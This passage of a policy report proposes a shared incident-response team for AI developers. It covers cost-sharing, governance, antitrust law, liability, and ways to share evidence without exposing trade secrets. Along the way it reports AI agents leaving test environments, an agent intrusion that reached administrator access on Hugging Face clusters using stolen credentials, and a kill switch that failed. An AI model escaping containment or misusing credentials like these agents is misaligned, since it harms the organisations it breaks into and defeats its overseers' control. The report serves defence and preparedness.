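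The first payment should depend on facts that responders know early, such as whether an agent has left its test environment. In the Hugging Face case, a requirement to identify the developer responsible would have delayed the payment until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

### Why companies may not pay

Mengesha argues that companies underinvest in preparation because it is a public good, which others can benefit from without paying. In AI, a company bears the cost when it slows its work, limits where it sells a model, or pays for standby capacity. Its rivals also benefit if the response team stops an agent that might have attacked them next, or prevents a disaster that would have brought harsh new rules for the whole industry.

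This can prevent a shared team from forming. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that six developers can buy response equipment for 60 and that members split the cost equally. Each member gains 20, but a developer that stays out still gains 15 if anyone else buys the equipment.

| Other developers that join | Net gain from joining | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 − 10 = 10 | 15 |
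| Four | 20 − 12 = 8 | 15 |
| Three | 20 − 15 = 5 | 15 |
| Two | 20 − 20 = 0 | 15 |
| One | 20 − 30 = −10 | 15 |
| None | 20 − 60 = −40 | 0 |

Staying out is better in every row. If each developer follows its own interest, nobody joins and each gains nothing, although each would have gained 10 if all six had joined.

The example leaves out some reasons for optimism. Developers deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that stays out this year might lose its rivals' help next year. One large company might also value the equipment enough to pay for all of it. If it valued the equipment at 80, it would gain 20 even with no partners.

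Mengesha also points to experiments based on climate change that give reason for pessimism. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much pollution would cause a catastrophe, even though they preferred to cooperate. Developers face similar uncertainty about how bad an AI incident could be and how their rivals would respond.

#### Excluding outsiders

Members could refuse to help developers that haven't paid. If this cut an outsider's gain from 15 to zero, a developer would do better by joining as long as at least three others joined. With only one other member, it would still lose 10 by joining, so developers may all wait for others to go first. A contract that takes effect only once four developers have signed would solve this, because they could sign early without risking having to pay for a smaller group.

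The members could instead require all six to sign before the contract takes effect. In theory this works even without excluding anyone, because one refusal would leave everybody with nothing. But the last company to sign could demand a discount, a form of the holdout problem Mengesha warns about.

Excluding outsiders completely is neither possible nor desirable. If the team shuts down an agent that was about to attack an outsider, the outsider still benefits. If the team refused to help with an outsider's runaway agent, the agent's victims would suffer because the outsider had chosen not to join.

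Charging outsiders afterwards would be better. In the example, an outsider with five paying rivals gains 15 and a member gains 10, so the outsider's expected charge would have to exceed 5 a year for membership to be the better choice. If each developer has an incident every other year, the bill would have to exceed 10 per incident. The outsider could refuse to pay once the danger had passed, unless it had agreed to the charge before the incident or the law required payment.

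#### Making membership a legal condition

A government could require every developer to belong to an approved response organisation before training its most capable models, much as US regulators require containment equipment before deepwater drilling. This removes the option of staying out and gaining 15, so all six join and each gains 10.

A legal requirement can also force developers into a bad deal. If the equipment cost 150, each developer would pay 25 for a benefit of 20, and would still join to stay in business. That could be justified if the equipment also protected the public, but the regulator would have to check that the equipment was worth its price. Developers could satisfy the rule with the cheapest team, so the law would need to specify what a team must be able to do.

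How members divide the cost also affects support. If the largest developer has 40% of the industry's revenue, a levy based purely on revenue would charge it 24 of the original 60, more than its gain of 20. If members instead split half the cost equally and the other half by revenue, it would pay 5 + 12 = 17, and a developer with 5% of the revenue would pay 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so both would gain. The largest developer might also have more to lose in an incident, which would make a higher share fair.

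### Would a rescue service make developers careless?

One objection to a shared team is that companies may take more risks if they expect others to help deal with the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs it 100, and better safeguards costing 4 a year would halve that chance. Without a shared response team, the safeguards save the developer an average of 5 a year, so they are worth buying. If the team reduces the cost of an incident to 50, the safeguards save only 2.50 a year and are no longer worth buying. The developer's average losses from incidents are then still 5 a year, but incidents happen twice as often as they would with the safeguards. Victims could be worse off if the team reduces the developer's losses more than theirs.

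A fee for each use of the team would restore the developer's incentive to invest in safeguards. With a fee of 40, each incident would cost the developer 90, and the safeguards would again save more than they cost. But the fee would also make engineers hesitate before calling, and the team exists to remove that delay. Charging for every incident, whether or not the developer called for help, would avoid that problem but give the developer a reason to hide incidents.

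Mengesha suggests a penalty that would be harder to criticise on these grounds, because it would punish inaction rather than requests for help. Under his proposed registry of response plans, companies would put up a bond or insurance and lose it if they failed to act when their own declared trigger was met.

Members could also set each other's fees based on independent inspections. A developer with poor monitoring or no working way to halt its models would pay more, even in a year without incidents. Inspections could make developers more careful than before they joined, as happened when US oil operators had to check whether their wells could survive capping.

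The danger is probably smaller for AI developers than in the numerical example, because they would still bear many of the losses from an incident even with a shared team. After the July intrusion, OpenAI had to shut down the internal research model behind most of the activity, rebuild a cluster and notify the owners of other services where its agents had used exposed credentials. A shared team could have sped up some of that work, but OpenAI would still have lost the research time.

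## Organising a shared team among rival companies

Once developers agree to pay for a shared team, they have to decide who employs the responders and who gives them orders. These choices affect how fast the team can act and whether a developer would trust it enough to call it for help.

### Four possible forms

Two developers could sign a mutual aid agreement, promising to lend each other people or equipment. An industry association could employ a team for its members. An independent coordination centre, with its own board and staff, could work with developers, victims and cloud providers. Developers could also retain the same commercial security firm.

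| Form | Speed | Trust | Independence | Coverage of non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise mutual aid | Fast if the partner has people to spare | Each developer has to trust only one rival, but that rival's staff see its systems | Low | None |
| Team inside an association | Fast for members that have practised with it | Builds on existing contacts | Moderate, since members pay for it and run it | Up to the members |
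| Independent centre | Fast at passing on indicators, slower at hands-on work unless it employs responders | Takes time to earn, but no rival employs the staff | High if its income is secure | Widest |
| Commercial firm retained by all | Hours, if the firm keeps enough people free | Rests on ordinary client confidentiality | Limited by its need to keep large clients | Anyone who can pay |

These ratings are judgements, because rival AI developers don't appear to have tried any of the four for incident response.

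Pairwise agreements are the easiest to start because two companies can sign one without waiting for anyone else. But connecting every pair among six developers takes 15 agreements (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and ten developers would need 45. A partner may also be busy when help is needed. If each developer has two three-week incidents a year, as in the earlier staffing example, a given partner is dealing with its own incident about 12% of the time. With two partners, the chance that both are busy falls to about 1% if their incidents are unrelated, but a mistake like Irregular's could occupy both in the same week.

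A team inside an association avoids the complicated contracts, but it can face a conflict of interest when it helps victims. If a hospital asks for help against an unknown agent and the agent turns out to belong to a member, the responders would be investigating one of the companies that pay them and sit on their board.

A commercial firm has a similar conflict, and a less obvious one between keeping one client's secrets and warning another. A firm working for six developers might notice the same stolen password in two clients' cases, yet its contracts could forbid it to tell either client about the other. Any shared retainer would need a clause that lets the firm pass indicators of compromise between clients.

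An independent centre seems the best fit, with a small standing team and a commercial firm on retainer for extra forensic staff. Victims could call the centre without knowing whose agent had attacked them. It would take the longest of the options to set up, and members would have to commit funding for several years at a time so that none could threaten to stop paying during an investigation.

### Where existing bodies fit

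The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a host for an association team. Its remit is to develop safety practices, support research and help members share information with each other and outsiders. It gives advice on incident response but doesn't appear to employ responders. Its six members don't include Mistral, Cohere, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum could quickly set up a shared list of emergency contacts, since its members already exchange safety information.

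Some developers have agreements with individual governments. Anthropic signed one with Singapore in October 2026 that covers technical exchanges on incident response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. That agreement does not let Anthropic call on a rival's staff.

The US government plans a coordination centre with a narrower job. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 directed the Treasury to coordinate an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that would find, confirm and fix software flaws. This could prevent some incidents, but responders would still need somebody to trace an agent or shut it down.

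Several recent pledges also stop short of creating a shared team, although their wording can suggest one. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere were among ten companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* quotes the call's promise "to formulate collective responses to emerging threats". The signatories also promised early warnings and shutdowns, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce these promises, and Google and Meta had not signed.

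Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House's AI accord. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its own internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

#### A centre for sharing information

Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incident reports second in importance among possible AI security projects, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness. The proposal is for "dedicated, trusted systems" to share threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among AI developers, other industries and government.

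Other industries give this job to an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Companies send it reports of attacks, and its analysts look for connections between them and warn the other members. US financial firms set up the first one in 1999. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

An AI centre of this kind would mainly speed up attribution. A victim could send it a hostname, and the centre would ask every developer about it at once.

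Each developer would still need someone to receive the question and search the logs. In guidance from October 2026, the US agencies recommend that organisations training or testing agents create inbound reporting channels, so that outsiders have a known way to alert them. The guidance is voluntary, according to the National Law Review. A centre could keep a directory of these channels and check every month that someone answers.

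Sharing also depends on what companies expect to happen to their reports. If a government department runs the centre, developers may worry that an early, half-understood warning will be used as evidence against them. If developers run it, victims may worry that it will keep quiet about a member's mistake. An independent board with members from both groups would reduce these worries.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

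Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that might seem the obvious place for a shared team. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation similar to FINRA, which regulates and is funded by US brokerage firms.

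The companies hope to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of December 2026, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

None of the published accounts gives SAFA a role in emergency response. The most detailed one, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out promises they have already made. The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because some members doubted that the government's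 testing centre had the resources to do so.

The reporting rules could still help a shared team. If every developer used the same severity levels, a responder would know from the first message roughly how bad the incident was.

SAFA would also lack the government oversight that FINRA has. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and has to approve its rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies had wanted federal oversight too. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. SAFA's powers to enforce its standards also remain unclear.

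Adding a response team to SAFA later would save the cost of building a new organisation. But a developer might hesitate to call for help if the same organisation would later judge whether it had met the standards. For this reason, NASA has long run the confidential reporting system for US pilots, so that they don't have to confess mistakes to the regulator. SAFA could avoid the problem by paying for a separate centre whose case notes SAFA's auditors can't read.

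A SAFA team would probably also start without some developers, since Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be part of SAFA's first round of assessments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His position doesn't rule out emergency help. Meta already belongs to the Forum, and one of its models was involved in the Irregular incidents.

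### Who gives the orders

The affected developer should keep command of its own systems because it will be accountable for the result. The shared team's lead would command the visiting responders and could refuse an instruction that would destroy evidence or endanger someone.

An incident that involves several organisations also needs a way to coordinate them. Emergency services often use a unified command, in which a leader from each organisation helps set common objectives and then directs their own people. In the July incident, OpenAI and Hugging Face could each have supplied a leader, while someone from the shared team kept a single timeline and list of indicators.

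Leaders can disagree, and an AI agent will keep acting while they settle it. Each organisation should therefore be free to protect its own systems at once, as long as it tells the others what it has done. For example, Hugging Face should never need OpenAI's permission to cut off network access.

The victim of an incident needs to know everything the agent touched, while the developer's lawyers may prefer to say little until they are certain. One responder can't serve both the victim and the developer well, so the team should give each a separate case lead. The team's charter should put the safety of people at risk ahead of members' commercial interests, and members should sign it before they know which side of an incident they will be on.

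#### When two members call at once

The earlier staffing example suggested that every team would sometimes be busy when a new call came in. The members need a priority rule before that happens, because otherwise each would argue that its own emergency should come first.

Suppose only one team is free. At 09:00 a developer reports that a thief has finished copying its model weights. At 10:00 another developer reports that its agent is moving through a hospital's network. A first-come, first-served rule would make the hospital wait, even though an hour's delay would do far more harm there.

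A better rule would rank calls first by danger to life, then by whether the incident is still spreading, and then by whether the caller could contain it without help. The time of the call would only break ties. The size of a member's fee should not affect the ranking, because the smallest developers probably have the fewest responders of their own.

Two companies that need the team at once would each have a reason to exaggerate, so the centre should rank their calls by facts they can show, such as a log of an agent's latest action outside the company. A duty officer employed by the centre should make the decision within minutes, and shouldn't own shares in either company or have recently worked for one. A committee of members would be slow and would include the interested parties.

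The developer that has to wait for responders should still get a remote adviser in the meantime. In the stolen-weights case, an adviser could help preserve logs and work out which safeguards the thief can now avoid. The duty officer should also be able to reassign responders if the facts change.

#### Non-members and open models

If non-members pay afterwards, the team can respond to dangerous incidents whoever owns the model. Members would still get a faster response, because the team would practise on their systems and know their staff.

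Incidents involving open-weight models need a different response. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't halt their copies and may not know about the incident. The call for help would more likely come from a victim, or from a cloud provider whose machines the agent is using. Responders could study how the agent works, warn other likely targets and ask cloud providers to close the accounts running it.

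Some open-weight developers are Chinese, including Z.ai, whose model helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. Legal and political limits could prevent a US-based team from working inside such a company. The two sides could still exchange a hostname or a stolen password through a network of response teams like FIRST.

Some companies outside SAFA are organising around open tools. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others announced in July. Its members pledged to build and share open tools. A response centre could work with the alliance to reach people who use open models and have no developer to call.

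### Comparing plans before an emergency

Even a well-run team can fail if the companies' plans don't fit together. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry is meant to reveal such mismatches in advance. A public authority would maintain the registry, which would work as a repeating cycle.

An independent technical panel with rotating members first assembles a library of scenarios. It chooses technical, economic and security emergencies and specifies the harm each could cause. Rotating the members should make it harder for one company or agency to control the choice.

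AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies then file their plans for each scenario. Each plan takes an "if-then" form, stating what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. All plans follow a standard format and carry a date, so others can compare them and see whether a company later changed its promises.

Next, the registry's staff compare the plans and look for gaps, overlaps and improvements. Suppose an agent of unknown origin uses stolen passwords to enter a hosting company's systems. A developer might plan to trace the agent through a cloud provider's logs from the past month, but the provider's plan might show that it deletes those logs after a week. Each plan looks sensible alone, so without the comparison the companies would discover the conflict only during the emergency.

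Drills and real incidents then test the plans. The panel uses the results to revise its scenarios, and the organisations can file better plans.

The scenarios could be widely available, while only the authority and the organisations involved would see the detailed plans. A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Auditors could also use an organisation's score to decide how closely to examine it.

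A minimal version needs scenarios, willing organisations, a body to review their plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an emergency without touching real systems. Mengesha thinks a group of developers or a single country could start one. Registries would need compatible procedures so they could connect later, but they wouldn't all have to follow the same rules.

#### How the registry could fail

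Mengesha lists several ways the registry could go wrong. The scenarios might be too narrow to cover emergencies that spread from one field to another, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, and some might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Companies could press the panel to leave out inconvenient threats, and officials could press it to add threats that expand their powers.

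Empty plans seem the most serious danger, because a reviewer can't tell from a document whether a kill switch works. OpenAI's kill switch failed when an agent got out in September. Drills that used the real tools, unlike tabletop exercises, would catch some of these failures.

The registry is also only a proposal, and Mengesha offers no trial results. He supports it with comparisons to other fields and argues that people will learn more from an imperfect system started early than from a perfect one that arrives late. Those are reasonable grounds for trying something that would cost so little.

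The registry would give a shared team information that is hard to collect outside working hours, such as who at a cloud provider can suspend an account, what evidence that person needs and how long it should take. The team would still need people to detect intrusions, read agents' transcripts and rebuild servers. The registry would also help less with an incident that nobody had anticipated, where experienced people matter most.

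### The "cartel" objection

Smaller rivals may see a joint safety body as a way for the largest developers to protect their position. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned who writes them, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reports. People in the industry also told The Information they worried that SAFA could make it harder for others, especially open-model developers, to enter the market.

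OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, replied to concerns about coordination by pointing to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other on safety. The Live Science opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that AI companies don't need to trust each other to cooperate, because an accident at one would damage all of them. It cites US nuclear operators, who founded a joint body to improve safety within months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

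Neither reply really answers Gomez. Airlines and nuclear operators show that rivals can cooperate on safety, but he was asking who controls the cooperation. His objection is strongest against a body that decides which models need testing or what tests they must pass, since those decisions can keep a competitor's product off the market.

A response team has much less power of that kind because it doesn't approve products. A small developer with few security staff also has more to gain from it than Google does. Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests it will accept joint commitments when governments and a wider group of companies take part.

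The objection would be stronger if a law required developers to join the team before training their most capable models. The founders could then stop a rival from training such models by refusing it membership or setting a high fee. Any such law should require the team to admit every qualifying developer on published terms, with a right of appeal to someone outside the industry. Independent directors should also hold a majority on the board.

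### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits the agreements rivals may make. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts condemn price fixing and similar deals almost automatically but weigh the benefits and harms of most other kinds of cooperation. Much of the confusion about AI safety and antitrust comes from treating very different activities as the same.

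| Activity | Competition risk | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data, such as a stolen password | Low, if companies leave out prices and product plans | A 2015 law protects it when the threat is to computer systems |
| Lending responders | Low to moderate, since visitors may learn a rival's plans | The same law covers help against such threats |
| Agreeing to slow development or withhold products | High, because customers get less choice | No general protection |

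#### Sharing data and lending responders

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts much of what a shared team would do from antitrust law. Companies may exchange signs of a cyber threat and help each other prevent, investigate or reduce one. The Act still prohibits them from using the exchange to fix prices or discuss future competitive plans.

The protection may not last, because Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep that provision. The Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill by that date.

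Sharing threat data would still be legal if the Act lapsed. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014, before the Act existed, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. But companies would lose the certainty that a statute gives them, and their lawyers might want to check each message before it went out. That could add hours to a response even if no court punished a company for sharing.

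The Act is also limited to threats to computer systems. It covers an agent that breaks into another company's systems, but probably not a user who asks several models for help with a pathogen, or a model that deceives its developer without attacking anything.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would fill some of these gaps. It covers loss of control over AI systems, biological and cyber threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says companies could share threat information and coordinate defensive measures in good faith, while the rules against price fixing and monopolies would stay in place. A director of the advocacy group Encode AI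 argues that companies would also "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

The bill's supporters have reportedly added it to the defence bill, so its prospects may depend on the same stalled negotiations as the 2015 Act.

#### Agreeing to slow down

Developers that agree to pause training together are in a much weaker legal position, even if their reasons are good. They would be agreeing to produce less, and customers might wait longer for better products.

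The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Anthropic has asked for a limited waiver from antitrust law. Lehane said in September that OpenAI did not need one to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because companies can share threat data or agree on a reporting format without a waiver, while a joint slowdown would be hard to defend without one.

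The Trump administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect established companies from new competitors, so the administration's complaint resembles Cohere's.

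The Banks–Schiff bill may go further towards a slowdown than Banks' description suggests. According to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, it would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI. They would have to send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased security risks. Those conditions are sensible, but the provision on delays and limits is likely to attract the most opposition. Supporters who mainly want faster emergency response might do better with a separate bill that covers only sharing information and providing help.

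During an incident, a shared team could drift from sharing technical information into arranging joint restrictions. Suppose it discovers that the same flaw lets agents escape from three developers' test environments. If it gets the three on a call and they agree to stop testing for a month, a competitor or regulator might call that a joint restriction. The team should send each developer the technical facts and the team's recommendation, and let each decide separately. Developers can still act within minutes, and there will be a record that they didn't bargain over their response.

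#### Government-sponsored agreements

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act offers another legal route. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Section 708 is permanent, while other parts of the Act expire unless Congress renews them.

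The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to set up an agreement that let companies coordinate medical supplies. It took effect in August 2020, months after the shortages began. AI developers would need an agreement in place before an incident. They would also have to accept government officials at their meetings, which might make some developers less frank.

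#### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows some whose benefits outweigh the harm and are shared with consumers. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. They can ask the European Commission for informal guidance on new questions, and a shared team could do this before it starts work. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive also requires member states to ensure that companies can share information about cyber threats voluntarily.

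A case about diesel cars shows what kinds of cooperation between rivals the European Commission punishes and allows. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The Commission told the carmakers that some of their other technical cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

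A common log format or emergency contact list for AI developers looks much like the carmakers' common filler neck. A promise not to release a better model looks more like the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning, although that agreement did not make people safer and the AI developers could argue that theirs did.

### Responders' liability

Visiting responders can cause damage of their own. They might shut down a machine that a hospital depends on, delete evidence or miss a back door that the agent left open. The 2015 Act protects companies that monitor their systems and share threat information, but it doesn't protect a responder who causes damage.

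A membership contract can settle many questions of access and liability beforehand. The company that calls for help should authorise the responders' access in writing, since entering a computer without permission can be a crime. It should also accept the cost of ordinary mistakes, while the team stays liable for gross negligence and deliberate harm. US states do something similar when they lend each other emergency workers, whom the law treats as agents of the state that asked for help. Without such terms, an experienced security firm might reasonably refuse to work on an unfamiliar company's systems until its lawyers had negotiated an agreement.

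A contract between developers can't stop an outsider, such as a hospital, from suing the responders. Insurance could cover part of that risk, but a statute would be more reliable. US oil-spill law protects people who help with a clean-up from many damage claims and makes the polluter pay instead. The protection doesn't cover gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or personal injury. A similar law for AI incidents would let responders act quickly and make the developer whose system caused the emergency pay for the responders' honest mistakes.

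## Giving responders access without exposing trade secrets

An outside responder may need to read a model's reasoning, search internal logs and learn how a company's systems connect. The same material would be valuable to competitors. A developer that doesn't trust a shared team with its secrets may call for help late or give responders too little information.

### What responders need to see

The table runs roughly from least to most revealing. The ratings are judgements, based largely on the July 2026 intrusion.

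| Material | How often responders need it | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Almost always, if the incident involves several organisations | Very little |
| Logs of an agent's actions | Almost always | Some of the developer's tools and tests |
| Customer data | Sometimes, mainly in misuse cases | Who the customers are and what they use the model for |
| Infrastructure maps | Often, to isolate machines safely | How the developer runs its research |
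| Unreleased capabilities | Sometimes, to judge what an agent could do next | What the developer may release next |
| Model reasoning | Often, if an agent acted on its own | Clues to training methods, and text to train a rival model on |
| Model weights | Rarely | The whole model |

Model reasoning is the hardest material to share safely, because responders often need it and rivals could use it. An agent's written reasoning may be the best evidence of why it attacked someone, but OpenAI cited competitive advantage in 2024 as one reason for hiding its first reasoning model's raw reasoning from users. Weights are easier to protect, since responders can usually ask the developer to run the model for them.

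#### How far indicators go

Much of the coordination in an incident requires sharing only indicators. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations in July through credentials, a hostname and a storage account, none of which revealed how OpenAI trains its models. A victim can also cancel a stolen password, or ask a cloud provider to block an account, without seeing any of the developer's research. Fixing the package server required little more disclosure. OpenAI worked with JFrog, which makes the software, to reproduce the flaws and check the patches. JFrog needed to know how its own product had failed, which reveals much less than the agents' full transcripts would.

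Indicators stop being enough when responders ask why an agent acted as it did, or whether it would do so again.

A developer's reply to a question about an indicator can also reveal confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to something reveals information by exclusion. If a victim asks six developers about a hostname, and five reply "not ours" while one declines to comment, everybody can tell whose it is. Developers should therefore answer the response centre privately, and the centre should put the victim in touch with the developer concerned.

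### Why companies hold back

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies stop sharing information when they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. They may also want to protect their reputation, keep information from attackers or comply with privacy law. A confidentiality agreement helps with only some of these concerns.

To protect trade secrets, a developer needs to control who sees the material and what they can take away. This control won't help much if the developer is worried about a lawsuit, because a court can order the developer or the responders to hand over documents. The developer would then need legal protection, or at least a way to keep its lawyers' advice separate from the facts.

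A company worried about its reputation is likely to find reasons to delay publishing an incident report. Members should agree on a publication deadline before any incident, when nobody knows whose mistake the report will describe.

A developer usually needs to keep information from attackers only for a limited time. It has good reason to keep quiet about an unpatched flaw, but much less reason once customers have installed the fix.

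Privacy law may require responders to remove names and messages they don't need, but it doesn't have to stop the investigation. The EU's data protection regulation recognises network security, including the work of computer emergency response teams, as a legitimate reason to process personal data, provided responders use only what is strictly necessary.

A developer that fears embarrassment can call a document a trade secret, and nobody can disprove the claim without reading the document. The developer should therefore give a reason for each refusal to share material, and a neutral person who has seen the material should check that reason.

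### Ways to protect the material

#### Agreements signed in advance

The basic protection is a contract that the developer and the shared team sign before any incident, so that nobody has to negotiate terms while an agent is still active. The contract should state what responders may see, what they may use it for, when they must delete it and who can approve publication.

Such contracts are hard to enforce. A developer may never learn why a rival suddenly improved its training method, and winning a lawsuit would not make the method secret again.

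#### Clean teams

A clean team is a group of people who may see a company's confidential material on condition that they don't share it with the company's competitors. Companies planning a merger often use one, because competition law treats them as rivals until the deal closes. The team studies both companies' prices or customer lists and gives managers only combined figures or conclusions.

In an AI incident, a clean team could read one developer's transcripts and send the others a warning that describes only the flaw and the fix. The team's members would work for the response centre and have no part in developing models.

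METR already works with several rival developers, and its precautions come close to those of a clean team. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR also trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

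Even with these precautions, an expert who spends a month inside OpenAI may later take a job at Anthropic and remember what they read. California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that ban people from working for a competitor. The expert would still have to keep OpenAI's secrets, but might use them without meaning to. Paying responders well enough to stay would reduce this risk.

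A clean team also gathers several developers' secrets in one place, which makes it a target. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others systematically probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) reports that both incidents had limited consequences, but it treated them as near misses and spent more on security.

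A response team would need tighter monitoring than METR described in February. METR's automated system escalates alerts that nobody has resolved after 12 hours. In July, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to one of the company's clusters in about 12 hours.

#### Tiers and labels

Tiered access means starting with the least revealing material and giving responders more when they need it. A developer might begin with indicators, then provide edited logs, then full transcripts, and let responders query the model only if they can't find something important in the transcripts. To get more access, responders would have to say what they still can't work out.

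Each request takes time, and responders don't always know what information they are missing. The contract could reduce the delay by listing events that automatically open a tier of access. For example, evidence that an agent had entered another company's network could give the shared team immediate access to that agent's transcripts.

Responders also need a quick way to tell each other how far a message may travel. Computer security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The sender puts one of these labels on each message:

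| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A security firm that serves several developers could warn one of them about a stolen password that another had reported if the report was labeled plain AMBER, but not if it was labeled AMBER+STRICT.

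The protocol relies on trust and has no legal force of its own. Senders can also choose a stricter label than they need. If a developer marks a hostname RED, the recipient can't ask colleagues to search their logs for it. A shared team could make AMBER the default label for indicators and ask for a reason for any use of RED.

#### Working on the owner's premises

A developer can let the response team examine its records on site instead of sending them out. The team uses the developer's computers, and the developer checks what the team takes away.

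*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* suggests a strict arrangement in which auditors who need a model's weights work inside a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a secure room of the kind that intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones, the room blocks sound and radio signals, and guards control the entrance. The paper acknowledges that such rooms might only delay a leak, but argues that the delay is worthwhile.

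Responders rarely need model weights, so a guarded room at the developer's site would usually be excessive. Travelling there could use up the first hours of an emergency, and the developer's staff would choose which records to load and could see what responders search for. A locked-down laptop that shows transcripts but blocks copying would be faster, although a user could still photograph the screen.

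#### Matching indicators without revealing them

Two companies can check whether they hold the same indicator without first showing it to each other. Each runs its indicator through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string, and they compare the strings. The same text always produces the same string, and there is no known practical way to reverse the function.

The companies first agree on a format, because changing even one letter changes the whole hash. Each then hashes its own list and sends the hashes to the response centre. If hashes from two companies match, the centre puts the companies in touch. Hashing is especially useful for stolen credentials, because anyone who receives a working password can log in with it.

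Hashing doesn't hide a value that a competitor can guess. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible internet addresses of the older and still common type (IPv4), so a computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 4.3 seconds and find the match. A random credential made of 30 letters and digits has 62³⁰, or about 6 × 10⁵³, possible values, which is far too many to try. Some hostnames are easy to guess because engineers often give servers descriptive names, and a competitor could hash a list of likely ones.

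Mixing a secret key into each hash would protect the list from outsiders who steal it, but a participating company could still guess the entries because it would have the key too.

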